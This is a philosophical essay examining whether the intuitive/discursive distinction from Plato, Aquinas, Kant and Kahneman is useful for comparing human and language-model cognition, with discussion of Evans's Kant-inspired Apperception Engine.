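# Intuitive and discursive thought as categories for comparing human and machine cognition

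## The two words and how to test whether they are useful

Philosophers and psychologists have long sorted thinking into two kinds. Intuitive thought reaches its object without intermediate steps. Discursive thought moves from one item to another, as from premises to a conclusion; the word comes from the Latin for running to and fro. Researchers now use the same division to describe what current AI systems lack and to guess what more advanced ones will be like. Its usefulness for these purposes is less clear than its long history might suggest.

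Two people are asked for 17 × 24. One remembers that the answer is 408. The other works it out by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Most people would call the remembered answer intuitive and the worked-out answer discursive. The two people differ in at least four ways. The one who remembers is quicker, feels no strain, and goes through fewer operations, at least of the sort a person notices. And if asked why the answer is 408, she can only reply that she remembers it, whereas the other can offer 340 and 68 as reasons. "At once" and "in steps" could describe any of these differences, and nobody has to choose between them here because all four classify the two answers the same way.

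Effort and number of steps do not always go together. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book on fast and slow thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses the same sum as his model of slow thought. The reader recalls a procedure learned at school, applies it in order and holds the intermediate result in memory. Muscles tense, heart rate and blood pressure rise, and the pupils dilate until the reader finds the answer or gives up. The answer to 2 + 2, by contrast, comes automatically. In these two cases the task with more steps also takes more effort, but Kahneman's longer lists of examples include exceptions. He counts telling someone your phone number and bracing for the starter's gun as effortful, though neither involves inference. He counts driving on an empty road as automatic, though it requires many small corrections, and also understanding simple sentences, which presumably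 requires sorting out which word goes with which. His lists sort activities by whether they suffer when something draws attention away, which is a reasonable way to sort them but does not measure the number of steps.

People can also state their reasons for some quick judgements. Kahneman claims that a reader would not be certain that 17 × 24 isn't 568 without spending some time on it. *Why 17 × 24 isn't 568*, a post on the Flying Colours Maths blog, responds on behalf of a reader named Alice, who would be certain. Since 17 is a little under 20 and 24 a little over, the product has to be somewhere near 400, and 568 is much too far off. This reasoning is quick and nearly effortless for someone with practice, but it has steps, and Alice can state them. Her verdict is therefore intuitive if judged by speed and effort, but not if judged by operations and reasons.

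The number of operations also depends on the level of description. The woman who remembers 408 would report a single step, but a great deal happens in her brain between the question and her answer. A claim that a mind or a machine answers "at once", without steps, is therefore incomplete unless we specify which steps count.

### The Greek pair and its later meanings

The pair is Greek in origin. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a line cut into two unequal parts, one for the things people see and one for the things they can only think, with each part cut again in the same ratio. The highest of the four sections belongs to *noesis* and the next to *dianoia*. Translators disagree about the English, and "understanding" has been used for both. A Boise State University teaching handout, *Analogy of the Sun* (2021), uses "understanding" for noesis and "thought" for dianoia, while Paul Shorey's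 translation of the dialogue uses "understanding" for dianoia and "intellection or reason" for noesis.

Modern reference works usually gloss noesis as immediate, intuitive apprehension and dianoia as discursive reasoning. Plato's text supports only some of this. His example of dianoia is geometry. Geometers assume the odd and the even, the various figures and the three kinds of angle, treating these as too obvious to need explanation. They then argue down to a conclusion, using drawn squares and diagonals to stand for the real objects of their inquiry. In noesis, the thinker treats her assumptions only as hypotheses. She works up from them to a starting point that needs no assumption, then comes back down, moving "through ideas to ideas". This movement is hard to reconcile with the modern gloss of noesis as immediate. Plato distinguishes the two kinds of thought by whether the thinker questions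 her starting points and whether she relies on images.

For Plato, the person who adds 340 and 68 is engaged in dianoia, because she takes the rules of arithmetic for granted. The person who remembers that the product is 408 is faster, but that does not make her the higher thinker. Earlier in the same book, Socrates compares people who hold a true opinion without understanding to blind men who happen to take the right road, and bare recall of a product seems to fit that description rather well. Plato would therefore rank such recall, today's standard case of intuition, below calculation, though he ranks noesis above it.

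Later writers kept the words and changed what they meant. In medieval theology, Thomas Aquinas contrasted *intellectus*, the inward grasp of a truth, with *ratio*, the step-by-step inquiry that leads to one. For Immanuel Kant, intuition is how an object is given to the mind at all, and human understanding is discursive because it works through general concepts. Psychologists since the late twentieth century have mostly meant a fast, automatic kind of thinking (System 1) and a slow, controlled kind (System 2). Someone who calls a machine "intuitive" might be using the word in any of these senses, and evidence that the machine is intuitive in one sense need not show that it is intuitive in another.

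### Language models in brief

The machines in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers have trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens therefore takes about two hundred forward passes.

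A language model asked for 17 × 24 may answer 408 immediately, or it may first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then give the total. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It can affect the answer because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to later forward passes. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

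The text of an answer does not show how the network produced it. The network may have stored the bare 408 from its training text or calculated it internally, and the written steps do not by themselves prove that the total came from them. People understandably call the first answer "intuitive" and the second "discursive" because the first looks like the answer of the woman who remembers and the second looks like her neighbour's.

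### Four tests of a category

Most possible labels are worthless because knowing that one applies to a thing doesn't help us infer anything else about it. In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2024) contrasts categories such as "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can infer a great deal about its teeth, diet and young, but learning that an object is round and green supports no such inferences. Philosophers call the more useful sort of category a natural kind. On the account Khalidi finds more plausible, members of a kind share a loose cluster of properties held together by some causal connection, though no single property has to be present in every member.

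Some philosophers set a stricter standard. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists suggested criteria, including that kinds should form a hierarchy and that one kind should not shade gradually into another. The chemical elements meet that standard. Chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no atom lies in between. Intuitive and discursive thought would almost certainly fail it, since a person can half remember 17 × 24 and work out the rest. Many categories that biologists and psychologists use every day would also fail, so failing would be only weak evidence that the distinction isn't useful. A fairer test would check whether different users sort cases alike, whether the features that the category groups together occur together, whether it points to a mechanism, and whether it helps predict new cases. "Mammal" passes this test with one or two minor problems, while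 "weed" fails as a botanical kind.

The first test is whether people who apply the words to the same case agree. Zoologists who examine the same bat, whale or mouse today will all call it a mammal. But whether a plant is a weed depends on who is asking, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want. Australia's federal government lists blackberry among the country's most problematic weeds, while growers elsewhere plant it for its fruit, and neither is wrong about the plant. "Intuitive" and "discursive" may have the same problem. A follower of Aquinas, a follower of Kant and an experimental psychologist could classify the same answer from the same model in three different ways, each correctly by their own definition.

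Bundled features are harder to judge, because features that usually occur together can still occur apart. Natural History Museum's *The platypus puzzle* lists warm blood, live birth, and milk for the young as the usual features of mammals. Nearly every mammal species has all three, but two very good anatomists in the early nineteenth century relied too much on this pattern. Nicol (2019), in *Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, Richard Owen and monotreme oviparity*, recounts that Geoffroy argued that the platypus laid eggs and so could not produce milk, while Owen argued that it produced milk and so could not lay eggs. The platypus does both, so each man was right about one feature but wrong to rule out the other. Weeds have hardly any bundled features from which to make such a mistake. Many of them grow and spread fast, but an oak seedling in a bed of lettuces is also a weed.

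In intuitive thought, the features that may occur together are speed, lack of effort, few steps and no statable reasons. They fit the example of a remembered 408, but fit Alice less well. Khalidi describes a complaint that critics make about intelligence tests: if intelligence is simply whatever the test measures, nobody can ask whether the test measures it well. Similarly, a researcher who defines intuitive answers as fast and then finds that they are fast has only repeated the definition. The test needs at least one feature that the definition leaves out.

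A mechanism explains why a category's features occur together. Mammals have hair and milk because they inherited both from common ancestors. By contrast, no process inside plants makes weeds unwanted. Jade is a more worrying failure than weeds. The name covers two distinct minerals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but it is so well established that many people might take jade for a single kind. Mental categories can have the same problem. Khalidi reports the suggestion that "memory" may not be a natural kind even though episodic memory (of events) and semantic memory (of facts) both are. "Intuition" could easily be a single name for distinct kinds too.

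Kahneman acknowledges that his labels explain little. He compares the sentence "System 2 calculates products" with "The butler steals the petty cash". The butler's theft explains why the money is missing, but the sentence about System 2 doesn't explain how anyone multiplies. He offers it as a description, shorthand for the fact that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, goes with dilated pupils and a faster heartbeat, and is a bad idea while turning left into traffic. Such a description can be useful, but most of these features involve the human body or the limits of human attention. A language model has neither pupils nor a heartbeat, so anyone who applies the label to machines has to show again that something connects the remaining features.

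Prediction deserves the most weight, because nobody can change a forecast afterwards to fit the result. In the case of the platypus, the category "mammal" does better on this test. Richard Owen's *On the Mammary Glands of the Ornithorhynchus paradoxus*, read to the Royal Society in 1832, gives the history. Everard Home had reported in 1802 that the female platypus lacked nipples. Geoffroy concluded that she lacked milk glands as well, and moved the platypus and the echidna out of the mammals into a class of their own. But Henri de Blainville listed the many ways in which the animals' anatomy matched that of mammals, and said he believed someone would eventually find the glands. In 1824 Johann Friedrich Meckel announced that he had found them.

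Geoffroy then examined a specimen himself and disputed the finding. The structure of the glands looked wrong to him, there was no nipple, and the openings were too small for the head of the smallest pin. He thought the glands were more like those that secrete a lubricating fluid in aquatic reptiles and fishes. So Owen dissected five apparently adult females. The glands ranged from an inch and a half to five and a half inches in length, and their size varied with the development of the reproductive organs, as one would expect if the glands served the young. Although the same category led Owen to a wrong conclusion about the eggs, De Blainville had used it to correctly infer the existence of an organ nobody had yet seen.

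A botanist told only that an unknown plant is a weed can infer nothing about its leaves, chemistry or relatives, but a gardener knows to pull it up. A label can fail as a scientific category and still be useful for a narrower purpose, and this may turn out to be true of "intuitive" and "discursive" as well.

### The question

The words "intuitive" and "discursive" are useful if applying them to a piece of cognition helps us compare a human mind with a machine or predict what the machine will do. Whether they help could depend on what the words mean and what they are applied to. They might be useful for people but not for language models, or useful for models only when "intuitive" means "without a chain of thought".

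Whether machines think, or are conscious, is a separate matter. "Thought" here only has to mean the process that leads from a question to an answer. Someone who is sure that no machine thinks can still ask whether a model is more likely to reach 408 if it first writes down 340 and 68, and what sorts of sum it will get wrong without writing such steps down. After looking into the same facts, even a person convinced that language models are conscious could decide that both labels are useless.

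## Aquinas on angels and humans, applied to machines

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, explained human thought partly by comparing it with the thought of angels. He believed angels exist, but a reader who doesn't can treat them as a thought experiment. His angels have minds but no bodies, so the comparison helps show which features of human thought belong to thought in general and which come from being human. Several recent writers have added computers to the comparison. They mostly accept Aquinas's distinction but disagree about where computers belong.

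### Why humans have to reason

In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, question 58 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether angels think discursively. He counts knowledge as discursive when a thinker moves from something she knows to something she didn't know before. Seeing one thing through another, as when a person sees an object and its reflection in a single look, isn't discursive because she hasn't moved from one to the other.

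Suppose a student knows what a triangle is but not that its angles add up to two right angles. She can find this out by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The angles at the other two corners reappear on either side of the angle at the first, and the three together make a straight line. In grasping what a triangle is, an angel would grasp everything that follows from it, including the sum of its angles, so he would not need the extra line. Aquinas allows that angels know what a syllogism is, so an angel could presumably follow the student's proof, but he would not learn anything from it.

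Article 4 extends the point from proofs to single statements. A person judges whether a triangle has some property by joining a predicate to a subject, which Aquinas calls composing, or by separating the two, which he calls dividing. She needs to do this, as she needs to reason, because her first grasp of the triangle doesn't show her everything it contains. Even a single judgement made without argument therefore belongs to the human way of knowing, so counting steps wouldn't capture Aquinas's distinction.

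For Aquinas, angels are the most intuitive created minds. An angel sees the conclusion in the principle, so he has the answer together with all the reasons for it. He differs in this from a woman who remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 but can give no reason for it.

Aquinas thinks human thought is weaker than angelic thought because of the "feebleness" of our intellectual light. He compares angels to the heavenly bodies, which in his astronomy have their full perfection from the start, and humans to earthly bodies, which reach theirs through change. The astronomy is obsolete, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since someone who has to infer a truth doesn't yet have it. Inference also allows errors. A person who builds up a definition from parts may join parts that don't belong together (Aquinas's example is a "four-footed flying beast") or apply the definition of one thing to another. An angel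 grasps natures whole, so it cannot be wrong about them. Even demons, Aquinas thinks, are mistaken only about matters beyond nature, as when one sees a dead man and supposes that he will not rise again.

Quinn (1996), in *Aquinas's Model of Mind*, finds a tension in Aquinas's view of the human mind. Aquinas follows Aristotle in holding that the human mind properly works with the senses, and he insists that being joined to a body is good for the soul. Yet he keeps measuring humans against minds that have no senses, and compares us to slow pupils who need many examples before they understand. Quinn also wonders in passing what use it would be to know all the implications of a given proposition. The question seems fair, since most of what follows from the rules of arithmetic interests no one. But it doesn't refute Aquinas's narrower claim that, when a truth is worth knowing, already knowing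 it is better than having to find it.

Aquinas thinks that any mind, even an angel's, can grasp many things at once only in so far as they fall under one concept. People, for example, can take in a continuous whole with one look, but not each of its parts as a separate thing. Angels see things in God all at once. But when an angel uses the concepts God gave him at his creation, he cannot consider things that fall under different concepts at the same time. He presumably has to take them in turn, so his thought would involve succession without being discursive.

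### Two acts of one power

Aquinas argues in *Whether the reason is distinct from the intellect?*, article 8 of question 79, that *intellectus* (insight) and *ratio* (argument) are two acts of the same power, not separate faculties. They are related as rest is to movement, or as possessing something is to acquiring it. The same nature that carries a thing towards its place also keeps it there, so explaining why it stops requires no second power.

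Human reasoning begins and ends in *intellectus*. People reason from first principles, which they grasp directly, and return to those principles to check their conclusions. The usual example is that nothing can both be and not be at the same time and in the same respect. A creature with no *intellectus* could not reason at all, because it would have nothing to reason from. Humans therefore have a small share in the angelic way of knowing. In *De veritate*, Aquinas calls such a share a "slight participation" and adds that the lower nature doesn't fully possess it. In *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, the Dominican theologian Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange compares the higher angels, which have fewer and broader ideas, to a sage who can hold a whole branch of knowledge in a few simple principles.

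The English words "discursive" and "intuitive" appear together in Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667), where the angel Raphael tells Adam that reason comes in both forms. He says that discourse is "oftest yours" and that intuition belongs mostly to angels, the two "Differing but in degree, of kind the same". Aquinas also denies that angelic and human knowledge belong to different genera, and says they differ as the perfect from the imperfect. But Milton's universe consists of "one first matter", which is more refined in the creatures nearer to God. Raphael eats human food and tells Adam that human bodies may in time turn to spirit and rise. Aquinas's angels have no matter, and humans cannot become angels by refinement. On Milton's scale a material thing could become steadily more intuitive, which is roughly what someone would have to assume to argue that computers approach intuition as they get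 faster.

### Computers beside angels

In *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology*, a paper for the 20th World Congress of Philosophy, Howard Kainz compares eleven features of personal computing with Aquinas's account of angels. Read-only memory, which programs cannot change, resembles the ideas that angels have from their creation. New software that does everything the old version did resembles the higher angels, who know everything the lower angels know but through fewer and broader concepts. Kainz offers these as suggestive analogies. Only two of the eleven bear directly on the difference between knowing at once and knowing in steps.

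Kainz compares a computer's multitasking, such as printing a document while copying files, with an angel's ability to know many things together. But Aquinas's angel knows many things together by understanding them as one, under a single concept. Printing and copying remain separate operations even when they run at the same time, so multitasking does not bring a computer closer to the way an angel knows.

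The other is speed. Data in a fast cache reaches the processor with almost no delay, and an angel has "no matter to slow it down", so Kainz treats both as approaching the instantaneous. But Aquinas describes discursive thought as moving from the known to the unknown, and never says that it is slow, so thought that makes this movement in a nanosecond is still discursive. Kainz concedes that computers work by "linear, sequential operations". An updated version of his text, Catholic Exchange's *How Is an Angel Like a Computer?* (2011), raises the clock speed it gives for a good processor from 200 megahertz to 2 gigahertz and keeps the concession. The concession still held after that tenfold increase, and it's hard to see why another would change that.

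Kainz suggests that the gap between angels and computers might be narrower on other accounts of angels. Medieval theologians disagreed about whether angels lack matter. Duns Scotus held that they have an "incorporeal" kind of matter and concluded that they must reason discursively in some way. Such angels would differ less from computers, and Milton's would presumably differ even less.

Chua (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, replies that no Thomist can accept this solution, because Aquinas holds that matter of any kind would prevent a mind from always being in the act of knowing. Chua argues that a computer could become better and faster without limit but would remain "ultimately sequential, and hence less excellent". Implanted microchips might help someone think faster but would not make them more like an angel. Chua instead recommends the gifts of the Holy Spirit,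 which he thinks give people a real share in intuitive knowledge.

Operating in sequence is not enough to show that a computer lacks intuition. Aquinas limits what angels can grasp together, which implies that they consider some things one after another, yet this doesn't make them discursive. Human brains also go through many operations before a person grasps anything, yet Chua agrees with Aquinas that people know first principles without investigation. If a series of physical operations ruled out intuition in a computer, it should also rule it out in a person reading a proof. Chua can avoid this conclusion because he takes the human intellect to be immaterial, so that what happens in the brain is not the act of understanding itself. His argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about immateriality. He seems half aware that "discursive" doesn't quite fit computers either, since he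 puts their "syllogisms" in quotation marks and asks permission to use the word.

Language models also look angelic because they appear to produce whole essays in a moment. Dhananjay Jagannathan, who taught a university seminar on angels and AI, begins his essay on the resemblance for Public Discourse (2024) with a letter from the literary scholar Joe Moran. Moran told his students that they were not angels and would have to make meaning slowly, one word at a time. Jagannathan notes that, according to Aquinas, angels who visit people do not really speak, because speech needs a living body. They simulate the sounds of speech to convey something they understand without words. Jagannathan thinks a language model produces the same sort of imitation, but with no understanding behind it.

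He therefore denies language models both kinds of thought, saying that they have no understanding and that their output isn't discursive, even though it arrives in words and one piece at a time. To write a letter, he says, is to choose one's words reflectively and to change course as one sees more of the terrain ahead. A reasoning model can write a draft, find fault with it and start again, so he must think models lack something other than the outward ability to change course. He denies that they think because a language model, he argues, "does not aim to grasp the world at all" and has no purposes of its own, whereas every mind has a will. He uses angels to avoid the prejudice that only creatures like us can think, so a machine's lack of flesh should not count against it by itself. But he mostly asserts the claim about aims. He compares a model's output to an echo in a cave, but an echo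 only repeats what somebody has just said, and a language model can produce a sentence that nobody has said before.

*From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (Haselager, 2024) focuses less on ranking machines than on what people learn about themselves from the comparison. Medieval thinkers placed humans on a scale between animals and angels and compared them with each to find what one had and the other lacked. Haselager proposes adding AI to this comparison. Humans differ from angels because they must reason to reach the truth, and AI differs from humans because it can carry out the steps of reasoning without ever understanding what its conclusions are about. In the terms of question 79, this would be movement that never comes to rest. It would also have no starting point, since for Aquinas reasoning begins from something the thinker already understands.

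Haselager's evidence includes an exchange with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, about a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained and whose bathing suit is clean. In the model's answer, he wears the bathing suit to court. Haselager expects such errors to become rarer but says this won't matter, because they have already revealed a mechanism that works on word frequencies and lacks meaning. This is a slightly odd use of evidence, because if foolish answers support the view that a model understands nothing, sensible answers should count at least a little against it. His conclusion depends on a prior view of what understanding requires, which for him includes feeling. He says that comparing parrots with language models is unfair to parrots, since a parrot knows what hunger feels like. Aquinas would grant that the parrot has senses but deny that it has any knowledge of truth. The two writers therefore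 mean different things by "understanding", and a parrot has it only in Haselager's sense. Haselager also thinks that scientists may one day explain understanding and build it, and he admits that the line between smartness and understanding is still unclear.

### The Vatican's two descriptions of AI

*Antiqua et Nova*, an official note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, uses Aquinas's distinction between intuitive and discursive thought. Like Aquinas, it treats them as two modes of one intelligence, and it says that the intuitive grasp of truth "precedes and grounds argumentation itself" (paragraph 14). It also says that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas people who speak of a machine's intelligence mean only that it performs certain tasks. According to the note, they often presume that the mind's activities can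 be broken down into digitised steps that a machine can copy (paragraph 10).

Two of the note's descriptions of AI seem to conflict. According to paragraph 8, most current systems rely on "statistical inference rather than logical deduction". According to paragraph 31, AI "remains fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework", which imposes inherent limits. A reader of the first description might class AI as intuitive, since people often call a judgement intuitive when it rests on many past cases and no stated rule. A reader of the second might instead conclude that AI has *ratio* but lacks *intellectus*.

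The descriptions are consistent if "statistical" refers to how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion and "mathematical" refers to how the machine reaches it. One of the note's examples of AI is predicting the path of a storm. A computer does this by multiplying and adding numbers according to exact rules. The data may make it likely that the storm will turn north, but they don't guarantee it.

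On this reading, however, the inherent limits in paragraph 31 need further support. If exact arithmetic can produce a fallible guess about a storm, then knowing that a system runs on arithmetic doesn't tell us what kinds of judgement it can reach. Reading "logical-mathematical" as a description of the inferences themselves would supply that support, but would contradict paragraph 8. The Vatican also argues that human intelligence grows through a bodily life of sensation, emotion and relationships, and that AI has no body. That may be a good reason, but it would apply equally to a machine that deduced and a machine that guessed, and paragraphs 30 to 32, which set out the limits of AI, mention neither *intellectus* nor *ratio*. Paragraph 32 also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which is an odd qualification if the obstacle is inherent.

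### Whether the distinction was meant for machines

These writers would probably all agree that the student with the triangle is reasoning discursively and that an angel would not need to. They disagree only about how to classify machines, so for that purpose Aquinas's distinction does badly on the first of the four tests, agreement between users.

The disagreement comes from what each writer adds to Aquinas. If engineers worked out how understanding arises and built a machine that had it, Haselager would move the machine up the scale, while Chua would leave it where it was because it would still be made of matter. If a language model acquired purposes of its own and an aim to get the world right, Jagannathan would lose his stated reasons for excluding it, even if it kept writing exactly the same letters. If someone gave it a body and a childhood, the Vatican's main contrast would weaken,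 though the Vatican would surely find others. None of these judgments depends on whether the machine reaches its answers at once or in steps.

A Thomist can reply that this was to be expected, because Aquinas applied the terms to beings that can know truth and never meant them to sort mechanisms. In question 79 he writes that other animals are so far below humans that they cannot attain such knowledge, so he leaves them off the scale. In *De veritate* he grants them only a "natural prudence" that resembles reason. A dog is therefore not intuitive in his sense when it recognises its owner at once, or discursive when it tries three doors in turn. The same goes for instruments. An abacus reaches a product through many moves and a slide rule gives an approximate one at a single setting, but that does not bring the slide rule closer to angelic intuition. On this view, a person has to decide whether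 a machine knows anything before asking how it knows.

The reply seems right as an interpretation of Aquinas, and it largely answers the charge that his distinction is vague. People who use the distinction agree about how it applies to knowers, but disagree about whether machines are knowers. A Thomist who accepts the reply, however, can no longer use the distinction to show what machines lack, because he must decide whether they understand before he applies it. He also has to give up Chua's conclusion that computers rank below angels because they are sequential, along with Kainz's friendlier comparison. Aquinas has very little to offer engineers who call one model's answer intuitive and another's discursive, because they are usually talking about how many steps each answer took.

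## Kant's discursive understanding, applied to machines

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Immanuel Kant uses "intuition" to mean a representation that relates directly to a single thing (A19/B33, where A and B stand for the first and second editions). He does not mean a hunch. A person looking at the mug on her desk has an intuition of that mug. The concept "mug" relates to that mug only indirectly, through features it shares with other mugs (A68/B93).

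Kant calls human understanding discursive because it knows things through general concepts. It cannot supply the things those concepts apply to, so it depends on the senses for them. Knowledge therefore combines intuition and concept, and someone who recognises a mug in a fifth of a second has used both. Thought can be discursive at any speed. Remembering that 17 × 24 is 408 is discursive in Kant's sense, and so is working it out. A sudden hunch that a stranger is angry is also discursive, because it applies the concept of anger to him.

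### An understanding that needs no input

Kant contrasts human understanding with an understanding that could intuit. Self-consciousness alone would give such a mind everything it knows, whereas ours must get its material from the senses (B135). His example is a divine understanding, which would bring objects into existence by representing them (B145). It would have no use for the categories, Kant's twelve most general concepts, such as substance and cause, because they order material that comes from elsewhere.

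Kant develops the idea of an intuitive understanding in sections 76 and 77 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). People distinguish what is possible from what is actual because having a concept of a thing leaves open whether the thing exists. Whatever an intuitive understanding represented would be actual. It would also go from the whole to the parts. The concept "tree" doesn't specify how many branches the tree outside has, so a human being has to find out and build up a picture of the tree from its parts.

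Kant needs this contrast to explain why living things puzzle us. The parts of an organism seem to depend on the whole, and we can make sense of this only by treating the organism as if someone had designed it. A different kind of mind might not need to do this. Kant doesn't claim such a mind exists, only that the idea of one contains no contradiction and shows that ours is not the only conceivable kind. Even Aquinas's angels would not have such a mind, since they receive their concepts from God and do not create what they know.

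No existing machine has an intuitive understanding either. A language model needs training text and a prompt, and a robot needs sensor readings. Making them faster would not remove this dependence. The closest exception might be a video game, in which a castle exists because the program represents it. But programmers supplied the castle's walls and towers, and it exists only in the game. Novelists invent castles in a similar way, and they do not have a divine understanding.

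A machine can be neither intuitive in this sense nor discursive. A thermostat responds to the temperature of the room but applies no concept to it. To count as discursive, a machine would have to apply concepts under rules and unify what it receives into a representation of one world. Kant uses weight to illustrate the difference between association and judgment (B142). Someone who has only associated two experiences can say that when he lifts a body he feels its pressure, while someone who judges that the body is heavy makes a claim about the body that holds no matter who lifts it.

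### Schlicht on deep learning

Tobias Schlicht discusses whether neural networks do anything like this in his chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Kim and Schönecker (2022). He points out that Kant uses "cognition" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a system needs only to represent something, and Schlicht allows that an unconscious machine might do so. In the narrow sense, which Kant treats as the proper one, cognition is a conscious representation of a given object and some of its general features. In this sense, no machine has cognition unless it is conscious. Schlicht notes that few cognitive scientists share this view.

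Schlicht's evidence comes from image classifiers that predate today's language models. Will Landecker trained one to tell photographs with animals from those without, and found that it was classifying every picture with a blurred background as containing an animal. Other researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a library. Cameron Buckner, whom Schlicht counts among the optimists, argues that the layers of such networks nonetheless perform a real kind of abstraction, which partly vindicates both Kant's account and those of the empiricists. Judea Pearl thinks the networks learn only associations, and could not work out what would happen if someone intervened or what would have happened if things had been different. Schlicht leaves the dispute for future evidence to settle.

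Landecker's network does seem to follow a general rule, but it appears to lack an object. It sorts photographs, and its errors give no sign that it represents an animal that could just as well stand in front of a sharp background. The network resembles the man who associates lifting with pressure but never judges that the body is heavy. But the errors are weak evidence that the network has no concepts. A child who takes everyone in a white coat for a doctor has the concept of a doctor and applies it by an unreliable mark. The failures of these older classifiers are also weak evidence about current systems.

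### The Apperception Engine

Richard Evans, a computer scientist, built a program based on Kant's account of the mind. It is called the Apperception Engine, after Kant's word for the self-consciousness that unites a person's representations. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the program and its tests. The program receives a short sequence of sensor readings, such as "sensor a is on", and searches for a theory that would produce them. A theory consists of objects, properties, a starting state, rules for how things change, and constraints on what can be true together. It may also include objects and properties that no sensor has detected.

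Explaining the readings is not enough. A theory must also meet four conditions of unity, which Evans bases on Kant:

- Spatial unity: chains of relations connect all the objects.
- Conceptual unity: every concept belongs to some constraint, for example that a sensor is either on or off and never both.
- Static unity: everything true at one moment satisfies the constraints.
- Temporal unity: causal rules link each moment to the next.

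One set of tests used cellular automata, in this case rings of eleven cells that switch on and off depending on their own state and their neighbours'. The program received the state of each cell over several steps, but not which cells were neighbours. In one case it posited a relation that amounts to "immediately to the right of" and two rules that accounted for every change.

A task counted as solved only if the program predicted every hidden value correctly. It solved 249 of 256 cellular automata, 22 of 30 rhythms and nursery tunes, and 23 of 30 letter puzzles of the sort found in intelligence tests (a, b, b, c, c, d, d, e, e, ...). It also solved 17 of 20 tasks that combined light and touch sensors, and 18 of 20 in which moving objects hid one another. These are good results from very little data. Evans and colleagues describe the letter-puzzle score as human-level, but they cite only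 an earlier study of 25 students. The neural networks they used for comparison did much worse, but these were small and learned from one short sequence at a time, so their scores are almost no guide to how a language model trained on a large part of the internet would do.

The researchers removed some of Kant's conditions to test whether they affected accuracy. Without conceptual unity, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 5.3% on the cellular automata and from 73.3% to zero on the music. Without spatial unity, it fell only to 95.7% on the automata and did not change on the music. The researchers write in the introduction that performance deteriorates noticeably when each of the four conditions is removed, but they report experiments removing only these two.

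Even the large drop is less impressive than it looks. In the program's language, a fact stays true until something incompatible with it becomes true. Without constraints, no facts are incompatible, so a sensor that has once been on stays on forever. The result shows that the program needs some way for one fact to exclude another, which is consistent with Kant but also with many other theories.

The four conditions also allow theories that explain nothing. If a sensor reads on, off, on, off, on, off, on, a theory can posit seven hidden states, one for each moment, with a rule leading from each to the next. Evans and colleagues show that a theory of this kind can always meet the conditions, and call it "degenerate and unilluminating". So unity in Evans's sense cannot be sufficient for understanding a sequence, though it may be necessary. The program avoids degenerate theories by looking for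 the shortest theory.

The first version received readings that someone had already sorted into categories such as "on" and "off". In his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume, Evans describes a later version that has to do more of this work itself. It receives fifty noisy readings, one at a time, from two light sensors and has to group those that belong to the same moment. It sorts the shades of grey under two concepts and posits a third object, which no sensor detects. It then explains the readings by a state that passes from one object to the next around a ring.

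Evans's program is the clearest case of a machine that is discursive in a functional sense. It brings particular readings under general concepts, and its rules hold for every object of a type. Kant thinks that a person must be able to attach "I think" to any of her representations, and Evans acknowledges that the program has nothing that corresponds to this. Anyone who uses "cognition" in Kant's narrow sense would therefore deny that the program has it.

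### Synthesis without a self

Kant calls the activity of combining representations into a unity "synthesis". The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi doubts that synthesis requires a self of the usual kind. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, a reply to the media theorist Shane Denson, she argues that language models perform synthesis and that the unity they produce is "that of a structure, not a self".

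Fazi's argument starts from Kant's account of the subject that unifies experience. Kant describes this subject as an unobservable logical condition of thought, "wholly empty of content", rather than an individual with a biography. Fazi reasons that if the subject need not be a person, it need not be human either. She claims that all production of language, by people or machines, combines representations into unified structures, and that a model's output is therefore real language rather than mere imitation. She denies that language models copy human synthesis, and she reserves judgement on whether they understand anything.

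Fazi is right that Kant's subject is not a personality, but in Kant's theory the representations it unites must still be ones that a single thinker could recognise as her own. A structure can be unified without meeting this condition. The arches of a bridge form a unity, but no one thinks the bridge could recognise them as its own. Fazi could answer that a bridge doesn't represent anything. That would rule out the bridge, but her argument would then depend on representation rather than unity, and she would have to explain what makes a model's internal states represent something.

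Fazi's claim is also very broad. A program that inserts a customer's name into a standard letter combines pieces of language into a whole. If this counts as synthesis, synthesis is too common to show that language models are discursive. If it doesn't, she needs a stricter kind of unity. Kant offers one in the example of the heavy body, where the parts of a judgement belong together because of how the object is. Her argument from structure doesn't establish whether language models achieve that kind of unity.

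### Whether transformers lack categories

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. A Kantian might object that they cannot be discursive because they have no categories. Nobody designs a transformer with a component for substance or cause, so whatever it has in place of these concepts must come from training.

If Evans reads Kant correctly, the absence of a category from a transformer's design wouldn't show that the trained network lacks it. He argues in Kim and Schönecker's volume that the categories are not innate in the mind either. On his reading, a mind starts with a set of capacities and a few basic relations, such as succession and incompatibility, and derives the categories by using these to make sense of what it receives. It also wouldn't matter that nobody can read the network's rules. Evans prefers explicit rules because people can check them, but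 he mentions a neural network whose rules apply to all objects in all situations even though they exist only as numbers in its connections.

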